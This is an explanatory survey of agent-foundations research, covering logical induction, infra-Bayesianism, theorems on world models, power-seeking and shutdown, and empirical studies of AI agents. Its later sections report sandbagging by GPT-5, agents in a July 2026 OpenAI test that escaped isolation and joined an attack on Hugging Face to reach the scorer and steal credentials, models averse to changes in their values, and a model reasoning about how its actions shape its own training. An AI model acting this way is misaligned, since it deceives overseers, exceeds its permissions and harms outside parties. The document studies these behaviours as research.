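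A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices against which no efficient trader can make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose its trades on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The Dutch book condition is stricter, because it also rules out sure losses that would take a trader a million years to find.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can generate such prices. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one pool and finds prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing. To ensure that such prices exist, it allows only traders whose orders change smoothly with the price. Without this restriction, traders could buy the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, so no price would balance the market.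 With smooth trading, there is a price in between at which the pool neither buys nor sells.

These prices have many good properties, because a trader could profit from any efficiently detectable pattern that the prices kept failing to reflect. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as *n* grows. If a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, a logical inductor learns to expect this for new inputs long before anyone could finish running the program on them. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the trust doesn't require a proof that those future beliefs are correct.

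The guarantees cover only what happens eventually, and no program can calculate how long that will take for every statement. If one could, we could decide whether any given statement is provable. We would calculate when its price must be close to $1 if it is provable, and then check the price. The price of an unprovable statement stays away from $1 in the limit, so we would always get an answer. Logicians proved in the 1930s that no general method for doing this exists.

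The algorithm is also extremely slow, and nobody can direct it to focus on a particular question. It doesn't solve the problem of the $5 and $10 notes either. Once a program has proved that it will take the $10, the price of "I take the $5" falls to zero, and nothing guarantees that the program will have sensible beliefs about what would happen if it took the $5. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They suggested building a simpler version for a limited subject, with a small collection of fast traders, and testing whether it works.

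### Planning with incomplete hypotheses

Logical induction is for agents that can't work out everything their hypotheses imply. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the world. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some of these probabilities open. It is a set *C* of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

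min[*P* in *C*] E(*u* | *P*, π),

which is the lowest expected utility that π has under any distribution in the set.

Suppose every second digit in a sequence is 0, and a process too complicated to model produces the others. An ordinary Bayesian has to predict all the digits, and bad predictions about the complicated ones may lead it to abandon a hypothesis that was right about the zeros. An infra-Bayesian can use "every second digit is 0" as a hypothesis by itself. If it bets on the digits, it can secure its winnings on the zeros without relying on guesses about the rest.

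The rule also fits the usual choices in Ellsberg's experiment. If the agent considers every possible number of black balls, the worst chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so it bets on red. It also prefers "black or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3, to "red or yellow", whose worst chance is 1/3. Elga and Gustafsson's money pump threatens agents like this, because new evidence can reverse their preferences. An agent that follows Kosoy and Appel's rule for learning avoids such reversals. It keeps track of what was at stake in the cases that didn't happen, so it sticks to its original plan.

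Roughly, if one of the agent's hypotheses is correct, even if incomplete, and the agent can recover from early mistakes, it will eventually do about as well as that hypothesis guarantees. The guarantee is weak if the hypothesis leaves too much unspecified, because every policy may then have a terrible worst case. The designer still has to decide how much to leave unspecified, and finding the policy with the best worst case can take even more computation than ordinary Bayesian planning.

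### The rise and decline of MIRI's programme

In 2013 the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned about the risks of advanced AI, renamed itself MIRI and shifted from outreach to mathematical research. The FairBot work came out of a workshop it held that April. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein later set out MIRI's main research problems in an agenda called "Agent Foundations", and Demski and Garrabrant's four problems are largely a reorganisation of it.

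In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. In 2020 it said that a separate, newer line of research, which involved more engineering, had largely failed. At the start of 2024, it made policy and public communication its priorities because it thought technical research was very unlikely to make AI safe in time. It parted with its agent foundations team later that year. MIRI's stated reason was a lack of time, and it did not say it had found the problems to be misconceived.

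Researchers elsewhere have continued the work. Wyeth at the University of Waterloo and Hutter at Google DeepMind study embedded versions of AIXI. Several members of Duclaux's group are at ETH Zürich. Kosoy continues to develop her theory of learning. John Wentworth and David Lorell study when one agent's concepts can be translated into another's.

### Neither mathematics nor science?

Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues that the field differs from both ordinary mathematics and ordinary science. It is supposed to explain something real, while mathematicians can study any axioms that interest them. Scientists test their theories by experiment, but Altair finds it hard to think of an experiment that would help him. He argues that powerful agents don't exist yet, and that researchers already have the facts they need but don't understand them.

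Critics replied in the comments that people and existing AI models are agents of a sort, and that the models are easy to experiment on. If a theory can't explain either, there is little reason to expect it to apply to the first powerful AI systems, which may be just as messy. Altair's point about missing agents is also weaker now. Levine describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the AI platform Hugging Face after another AI agent gave them that goal.

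Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory and complained that it makes no testable predictions about current or near-future systems. Altair replied that he wants to make such predictions but, after more than three years, has no theory ready to test. Cole Wyeth offered the example of his own prediction that language models would be reasonably good at Solomonoff's prediction problem without extra training, and he says they are. He admits the connection is loose, and the prediction comes from the theory of ideal learning, not from work on Löb's theorem or trust in successors.

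Altair compares the field to Alan Turing's work on computation, which came before general-purpose computers. He thought Turing wanted to build better computers, but commenters pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics, whether a general method could decide which statements are provable. The correction helps Altair's case in one way, by showing that a theory can become useful even if its author had no practical aim and did no experiments.

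But Turing had a precise question and could tell when he had answered it. Alonzo Church had reached an equivalent definition of computation by a different route, which was good evidence that they had found the right concept. Researchers in agent foundations have also answered some precise questions, but they have not similarly converged on a definition of agency. Turing's success doesn't show how often such work succeeds, since most people never hear about the theories that led nowhere.

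Demski and Garrabrant instead defend their work by arguing that puzzles like the choice between $5 and $10 reveal mistakes in our basic concepts of agency, and they don't want developers to rely on those concepts when building powerful systems. They don't predict that an AI system will fail because it can't make such a choice. On this view, no single AI system could refute the work, so its value depends on whether better concepts eventually help someone understand or build something.

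It is also possible that MIRI chose good problems but carried out the programme badly. Its team was small, and its secrecy after 2018 made it harder for outsiders to check or extend its work. Altair thinks the field needs as many researchers as nuclear physics had. Richard Ngo used to criticise the idea that rationality has a simple theory like those in physics, but he now largely accepts it.

If poor execution was the main problem, larger and more open efforts should make faster progress. Some evidence supports this, since Duclaux and colleagues solved a problem only four years after Critch, Dennis and Russell published it. But secrecy can't explain why logical induction, which has been public since 2016, has not led to a widely used method. A shortage of mathematicians is also becoming a weaker explanation now that AI agents can write long formal proofs. The agents can't prove the right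 theorems until someone supplies the right definitions, and Altair says he and his colleagues are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

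## What does behaviour reveal about an agent's beliefs and goals?

Researchers can prove things about agents without agreeing on what an agent is. They can start with what a system manages to do and ask what it must know or want in order to do it.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, and the title became a slogan. In the paper, a regulator responds to a system's state, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if it keeps the outcome's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability, as low as possible.

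A helmsman keeping a ship on course turns the wheel one way for a wind from the left and another way for a wind from the right. In a calm he can either hold the wheel or lock it, and he steers just as well if he tosses a coin to decide. Conant and Ashby set aside regulators that choose at random like this as unnecessarily complex. The remaining regulators have a single response to each state of the wind, and Conant and Ashby called this mapping from states to responses a model.

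The theorem therefore covers only the simplest good regulators, and the "model" may contain no information. If one response is best in every wind, the helmsman always does the same thing, and that constant mapping still counts as a model. Low entropy is also an odd standard because it requires outcomes to be consistent but not good, so a helmsman who hits the same rock on every voyage meets it.

Some simple machines also seem to work without a model. Valentino Braitenberg imagined a vehicle with two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. This wiring steers the vehicle towards a light, although nothing inside it looks like a map of the room.

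In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator by changing what "model" means. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if, from some acceptable starting points, the combination stays acceptable forever.

The thermostat example shows how this leads to beliefs. The thermostat is set to 20°C, and its room warms or cools by half a degree per step. If it starts on, in a room between 19.5 and 20 degrees, then one step later the room is between 20 and 20.5 and the thermostat is off. After another step, both are back where they started. We can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 19.5 and 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 20 and 20.5. Someone who held the first belief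 and knew how the heating worked would move to the second after one step, as the thermostat does. They could use the temperature reading to form a more exact belief, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details.

Virgo and colleagues proved that an agent is a good regulator exactly when it has beliefs of this kind, according to which its goal is always met. This holds even for a doorstop, which has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes the way a detective's beliefs change with every clue. The apparent counterexamples therefore do have models, but some of those models are trivial. Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, and the observer still chooses the goal and the boundary of the agent. The theorem also assumes that nothing happens at random.

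### What an adaptable agent must know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered agents that continue to do well when their surroundings change. They found that we can work out from such an agent's choices what it must know about causes.

Suppose a doctor treats simulated patients, whom we can alter as we like. The standard drug is worth 1 if it cures the patient and 0 if the infection is resistant. The strong drug always works but has side effects, so it is worth 0.6. She can't test for resistance, so she should use the standard drug whenever the chance of resistance is below 40%. We want to know how often she thinks a previous course of antibiotics leads to resistance.

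We tell her that, with probability *q*, a patient has had antibiotics and the infection was then left to develop naturally. Otherwise, we have made the infection resistant ourselves. As we lower *q*, she switches from the standard drug to the strong one at *q* = 0.8. If *r* is the chance that antibiotics lead to resistance, the chance of resistance at that point is 0.8*r* + 0.2. This must equal 0.4, so *r* is 0.25.

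We then repeat the test with patients who have had no antibiotics. If she switches at *q* = 2/3, the same calculation gives 10%. Her choices therefore imply that she believes antibiotics raise the chance of resistance from 10% to 25%. Since we decided who had the antibiotics, this is a belief about cause and effect, not just about a correlation that might arise because sicker patients get more antibiotics.

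Richens and Everitt proved that repeating this trick recovers a causal model of everything that affects the utility. The *regret* of a policy is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If the agent has no regret under any of the changes we make, the recovered model matches the real environment exactly, because an agent with false beliefs would sometimes have chosen badly. Otherwise, as long as the regret is small, the model's error grows roughly in proportion to it. For example, if the true figure is 25% and the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.03, she might switch anywhere between *q* = 0.76 and *q* = 0.84, so our estimate would be between 21% and 29%.

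The proof relies on strong assumptions. We have to know the agent's utility function. If the doctor valued the strong drug at 0.8 instead of 0.6, switching at *q* = 0.8 would mean that she thought antibiotics never led to resistance. The agent's decision must not alter the parts of the environment that affect its utility. This rules out chess and most robotics, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. The agent must also know what we have changed, and cope with changes to every variable.

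Even then, there are rare exceptions. A cause that makes a payoff more variable without changing its average does not affect the choices of an agent that cares only about the average. The proof also assumes unlimited access to the agent's exact policy. Nobody has worked out how many experiments we would need if we could only watch individual choices, which Levine lists as an open problem.

### Goals with many steps

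*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents whose actions do change the world. The agent sees the full state of a finite environment and can always get from any state to any other. It receives goals such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", with at most *n* sub-goals in a sequence. It must achieve every such goal with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

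Suppose pulling a lever sometimes releases a ball. We let the agent aim for either at most *r* balls or more than *r* balls from 20 pulls, and we arrange for its first action to show which goal it has chosen. If the lever works 70% of the time, a perfect agent will choose "more than *r*" when *r* is 13 or less, and "at most *r*" when *r* is 14 or more. From this switch we can tell that the lever works between about 67% and 72% of the time.

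In general, if an action has a probability *P* of leading to some state, the estimate is wrong by at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose *P* is 0.5 and the agent is only half as successful as it could be. With 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.10, and with 401 it is at most 0.05. This bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of sub-goals, so even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Rare events are an exception because the bound can be larger than the probability itself. If *P* is 0.001, the bound for 101 sub-goals is about 0.006, six times *P*, so the agent may know almost nothing about such an event.

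Agents that care only about the next step don't need a world-model. An agent that wants to open a door immediately only needs to know which button is most likely to work, without knowing how likely that is. Richens and colleagues proved that the behaviour of even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

They tested their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The average error still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random. It also shows that less general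 agents contain a model.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, meaning that an agent can't become general without learning how the world works. The theorem supports this only in a limited sense, as they partly acknowledge. It shows that the agent's policy contains information about how the world works, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. An enormous table listing a good action for every history and goal would contain a world-model in the same sense. Many researchers mean more than this by "world-model", and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they apply the term to everything from learned simulators to systems that generate video.

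Even so, Richens and colleagues can conclude that an agent's policy reflects how the world really works, because they assume that the agent succeeds, which we can check. Savage's theorem cannot show this, because it attributes beliefs to anyone whose preferences are consistent, whether or not the beliefs are true.

### Do two agents share concepts?

Both methods express the agent's model in variables we chose. We asked the doctor about resistance, but she might classify infections differently. John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of *natural latents* partly answers the question of whether her concepts would match ours.

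A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell call it natural if it meets two conditions. First, once we know it, no part of the data helps us predict another. Second, we can still work it out if we lose any one part of the data. Suppose we toss a coin 2,000 times and split the results into two halves. If we know the coin's bias, the first half doesn't help us predict the second. We can also estimate the bias closely from either half alone.

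Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the tosses, and each explains them with a natural latent. We can work out Bob's latent from either half. If we knew Alice's latent but were still unsure of Bob's, the first half would give us more information about Bob's latent, and therefore about the second half. That would violate the first condition for Alice's latent. So Alice's latent must determine Bob's, and by the same reasoning Bob's determines Alice's.

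As Levine notes, the result still holds approximately if the conditions do. But many concepts won't meet them even approximately. With only three tosses, for example, nobody can work out the bias from two of them. Two agents with exactly the same concept can still want different things.

### Goals or mistakes?

Both world-model theorems assume that we know the agent's goals. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, researchers instead assume that they know how the world works and try to infer a person's goals from what she does. This is fairly straightforward if she always acts in her own best interests, but people make systematic mistakes.

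In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all her biases and errors. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

Suppose a woman always takes fruit from the office kitchen in the morning and chocolate in the evening. The table lists four explanations.

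| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Fruit in the morning, chocolate in the evening | Takes what she wants most |
| Chocolate in the morning, fruit in the evening | Takes what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine |
| Fruit at both times | Takes what she wants most, but gives in to temptation in the evening |

An assistant that wanted to help her would need to know whether to hide the chocolate. Watching her longer can't settle this, because all four explanations predict the same choices.

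Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner, as Solomonoff did for environments. Any such program can produce the woman's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The first three explanations are barely longer than that. For example, the third needs only the policy and an instruction to ignore all rewards. The fourth is longer because it also has to specify what counts as temptation and how strong it is.

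Simplicity therefore tends to favour the wrong answers. It also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite, in which the woman wants the reverse and is bad at getting it, because reversing both adds only a few symbols. These results depend on a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with psychological evidence. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's errors would have to include such details.

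To infer what people want from their behaviour, we need some assumptions about their goals or errors that the behaviour itself can't give us. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. A common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their errors are random. This rules out the perverse explanation, but it also implies that the woman wants the chocolate, because a random error wouldn't happen every evening.

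Another approach is to study how people plan in tasks where we know their goals, such as chess, and assume that they plan similarly elsewhere. We could also ask the woman what she wants, but her answer is itself behaviour, and we have to assume that she is honest and knows what she wants. These assumptions are often reasonable. People regularly agree about what others want, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that we already share such assumptions.

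### Measuring agency itself

Behaviour might show whether a system is pursuing anything at all, even if it doesn't settle what the system wants. Orseau and colleagues used their distinction between agents and devices to calculate how likely a system is to be an agent. In their example, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. An agent would head for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with occasional slips, while a device would react only to its last move and to whatever is directly in front of it. They start with even odds between the two hypotheses and update them by Bayes's rule.

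Suppose the triangle moves right for ten steps across empty cells, straight towards the red balloon, and the others lie in different directions. By their formulas, these moves have a probability of about 1/44 if the triangle is an agent and 1/286 if it is a device, so the probability that it is an agent is 87%. If we had considered 400 possible goals, only one of which fitted the moves, the 1/44 would fall to 1/4,400 and the probability of agency to 6%. The answer depends heavily on which goals we thought plausible beforehand.

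In *Discovering Agents* (2023), Zachary Kenton and colleagues instead define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. An ordinary thermostat fails this test, because it would still switch on in a cold room if we connected it to an air conditioner. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition as part of its own, but notes that AI researchers' conditions for agency are much looser than those for human agency.

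In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. Suppose a mouse can turn left or right and there is cheese on one side. If it always goes to the cheese, assuming that goal improves our predictions by 1 bit per choice, the maximum with two options. If it goes there 80% of the time, the improvement is about 0.28 bits, and at 50% it is zero. The thermostat scores very well if the goal is to stay near 20°C. But if we can pick any goal we like, every system that behaves predictably gets the highest score, as we would expect, since an unrestricted utility function can be made to fit any behaviour.

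| Approach | What the observer has to choose | Is the thermostat an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Which goals and mechanisms are plausible | Borderline |
| Kenton and colleagues | Which variables to change, and whether to include the designers | Not by itself |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Which goals to test | Strongly goal-directed |

David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that choices like these are unavoidable. They start from four common conditions for agency: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having goals, and adapting to circumstances. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a *frame of reference*, much as an object's speed depends on what we measure it against. For example, we have to decide whether the heater is part of the thermostat or its surroundings, and which goals are too trivial to count.

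This is a philosophical argument, not a theorem, but the disagreement over the thermostat supports it. The argument doesn't imply that every answer is equally valid, because two people who agree to use Kenton's test and to leave the designers out can settle whether a thermostat is an agent by rewiring it.

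## What have these theories predicted about AI systems?

Researchers can check whether theories of agency have correctly predicted how AI systems behave without settling whether a thermostat is an agent. Most of the predictions are older than the systems on which they can now be tested, which plan and act on their own for hours or days.

### Power as a means to most ends

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced goal-seeking machine would try to acquire resources, protect itself and stop people from changing its goals, because these things help with nearly every goal. For example, a chess program can't win games if someone unplugs it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalised the idea into *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means.

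*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into a theorem. Suppose a robot must choose one of four states and stay in it forever: switched off, or running in the kitchen, the hall or the garden. A goal assigns the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states in some order, and the best choice is the state with the highest average reward in the long run. Shutdown is best for only six of the 24 possible goals, so the robot should avoid it for the other 18. If the robot could run in 1,000 places instead of three, shutdown would be best for only about one goal in a thousand.

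The theorem also applies to more complicated environments, provided that one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another. For any initial assignment of rewards, shuffling them among the states produces at least as many goals that favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, keeping the maze and the ghosts but replacing the score with arbitrary rewards. Under most of these rewards, it is best to avoid immediate death, because death leads to a single final screen while survival leaves thousands of possibilities open.

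The result applies to agents that act optimally in a finite world whose state they can see. The part about shutdown also requires that their goals depend on long-run outcomes. For example, if a robot's goal depends only on its next step, and it can either switch off or enter the kitchen, switching off is the best choice for half of the possible goals.

Trained systems may not resemble these agents. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal, and that developers try to choose good rewards instead of shuffling them at random. The rewards in the theorem also depend only on the current state, so they can't express a goal such as "switch off whenever a person asks" unless the state records the request. The theorem therefore supports Omohundro's claim about *most* goals, but it doesn't establish which goals training produces.

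### The shutdown problem

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues explained why it is hard to build an expected-utility maximiser that accepts shutdown. Suppose a factory robot expects a utility of 10 if it keeps working, and its designers give it a utility of *s* for shutting down after somebody presses a button. The robot has a reason to keep people away from the button if *s* is below 10, and to press the button itself if *s* is above 10.

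Setting *s* to exactly 10 removes both incentives, but the robot is then indifferent to whether the button works, so it would make no effort to repair a broken one or to put one on any machine it builds. The designers would also have to keep adjusting *s* as the robot's prospects changed.

Elliott Thornley later proved that agents with complete preferences and a few other ordinary-looking properties will often try to get the button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even if they have to give something up to do so. This is why he proposed preferential gaps. Just as the graduate couldn't rank law and music, his robot couldn't rank shutting down today and shutting down next year. It would have no reason to give anything up to change the date, though it could still prefer more output to less for any given date.

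Some AI systems have behaved as Omohundro predicted. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes cases in which GPT-5, a 2025 model, deliberately did badly on tests to avoid losing abilities it could use for a long-term goal. But the goals in its instructions strongly affected how deceptively it behaved. This supports the claim that a model with a goal may protect its means of achieving it, but not the claim that models acquire such goals without being told to.

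### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible.

Two staff members of the AI evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have more than one motive.

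| Apparent motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that scored their work, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

AI systems classified the agents' motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the results carefully. The companies also disagree about why the agents acted. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers in order to cheat. OpenAI reports that most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it.

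On either account, agents with different tasks sought the same means, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. This fits instrumental convergence, but it isn't a strong test, because Omohundro and Bostrom made their claim about agents with very different goals. These agents had very similar final goals, since their tasks were all of one kind and they expected the same scorer.

Some agents also ended their own runs, or risked failing their own tasks, to get information for others. An agent that cared only about its own task would do this only if it was already unlikely to succeed. Some agents did reason this way, but others helped when they could see no benefit to themselves.

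Imitation of human text might explain this better. Language models learn from writing by people, who share tips, keep promises and join in with what others are doing. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing partly because its peers were taking part. Redwood Research also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, which is common in crowds but would be odd if the agents were carefully choosing means to an end.

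Attempts to reproduce parts of the incident give some support to both explanations. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) put 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 in each of its main runs and gave half of them tasks they couldn't finish. Stuck agents asked for help on a message board nobody had assigned to them, which is a sensible way to pursue their goal. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents contacted each other much more often when their instructions included an added sentence saying they had been trained to collaborate. The sentence gave them no new task or tools.

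Researchers could tell the explanations apart by changing whether stolen credentials would help with the task, and nothing else in the story. If agents took useless credentials just as often as useful ones, instrumental reasoning would be a poor explanation. Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison because it may have taught the agents to seek passing scores regardless of what they had learned from human text.

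### Do more capable models have more coherent preferences?

Coherence arguments imply that capable systems will increasingly look like expected-utility maximisers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 language models, using 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They had each model choose between pairs of outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair several times in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

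They then gave each outcome *x* a bell curve of utilities, with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)]),

where Φ(*k*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *k*. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are ½, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better one set of curves predicts all the choices, the more coherent the preferences.

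The curves fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, which suggests that the utilities are more than an as-if description.

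This is evidence of growing consistency, but the method can't detect every failure of coherence. The models can answer only "A" or "B", so they have no way to indicate that they have no preference. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, averaging over the two orders makes it look indifferent. A model could also learn a fairly consistent ranking by imitating what people write, since people seldom write that they would rather lose a leg than a finger. Nobody had been exploiting the models' inconsistencies, so the results don't show that competition removes them, which the coherence argument assumes.

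The researchers' widely noticed calculation that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life needs similar care. They fitted the curve *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country. On such a curve, a tenfold exchange rate means that changing the country affects the model's choices as much as multiplying the number of lives by ten. If the number of lives has little effect on a model's choices, even a slight preference between countries will therefore produce an extreme exchange rate.

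The findings on power and self-protection are mixed. Larger models were more averse to changes in their own values, as Omohundro would expect, though the researchers stress that this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes. The models moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI non-coercive power, but this tendency didn't grow with model size, and larger models were more opposed to coercive power. These are stated preferences, and an agent that dislikes power might still seek it to get something else.

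### Consistent goals or a hot mess?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It splits a model's error into a systematic part (bias²), which is the same on every attempt, and a random part (variance), which varies between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the random part's share of the total error.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and four models each give one or two answers, equally often if there are two.

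| Answers | Systematic error | Random error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 11 or 15 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| 10 or 12 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 7 or 13 | 0 | 9 | 100% |

The second model's average answer is 13, which is 3 away from the truth, so the systematic error is 3² = 9. Each answer is 2 away from that average, so the random error is 2² = 4.

The researchers applied similar measures to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, using science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question. Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning, even among attempts at the same question, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed the same or rose, and that trend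 was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But a higher incoherence score doesn't mean less reliable behaviour, since the third model in the table does better than the second on both kinds of error and still scores higher. A consistent goal can also produce random errors in outcomes, so a saboteur who breaks a different part of a program each time would look incoherent by this measure. The researchers chose tasks with clear targets and little risk that training had rewarded the wrong thing, and warn that systematic error could dominate where rewards are badly chosen.

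Mazeika and colleagues average over repeated answers and test whether the averages fit a single ranking, while Hägele and colleagues study the variation that this averaging removes. A model could therefore have a perfectly transitive ranking on average and still make erratic mistakes in a long programming task. Neither study directly tests whether a system's actions over several days serve one goal.

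The July agents offer some evidence on that question. They were often confused, but hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the same scorer. Working together may have made them more consistent, because they could correct each other's mistakes. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces random error without affecting systematic error. Averaging four answers from the model that outputs 11 or 15 reduces its random error from 4 to 1 and its incoherence from 31% to 10%.

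### Do trained systems pursue reward?

AIXI would seize control of its reward signal if it expected that to increase its reward. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that we shouldn't assume the same of trained systems. In reinforcement learning, reward adjusts a network's internal connections, strengthening whatever led to the rewarded action. The network doesn't have to represent reward or have it as a goal.

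In early experiments, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still skilfully avoiding obstacles. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to go right. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

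More recent language models pay much more attention to what earns reward. OpenAI reports that, towards the end of reinforcement learning, models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about a test's purpose and what it rewarded that researchers struggled to tell whether the models thought they were in training. For instance, a model might correctly notice that it is in a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying every instruction.

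The July agents also aimed for high scores, but they weren't simple reward maximisers. According to Redwood Research, they could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out within hours. They kept working to satisfy a stricter scorer that didn't exist. Turner's argument allows for this, since he denied only that reward *must* become a system's goal. But it gives little help in predicting which goal a system will learn. Levine says a theory that could predict an AI system's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

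Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Earlier discussion of this subject relied mostly on qualitative arguments. The method is closer to population genetics than to the theory of ideal agents, because it tracks how often a trait appears without assuming that the model maximises anything.

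Some newer evidence also supports Omohundro's prediction that agents will protect their goals. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considers how its actions might influence later training. For example, it may reason that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future models. It did this unprompted, in tests that didn't mention training.

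A model that reasons this way could pretend to share its developers' goals during training to keep different ones. GLM-5.3 instead seemed to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit came from reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. If so, the model may not have started with a goal and then worked out that it should protect that goal, which is the sequence Omohundro assumes in his argument.

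### What the theories missed

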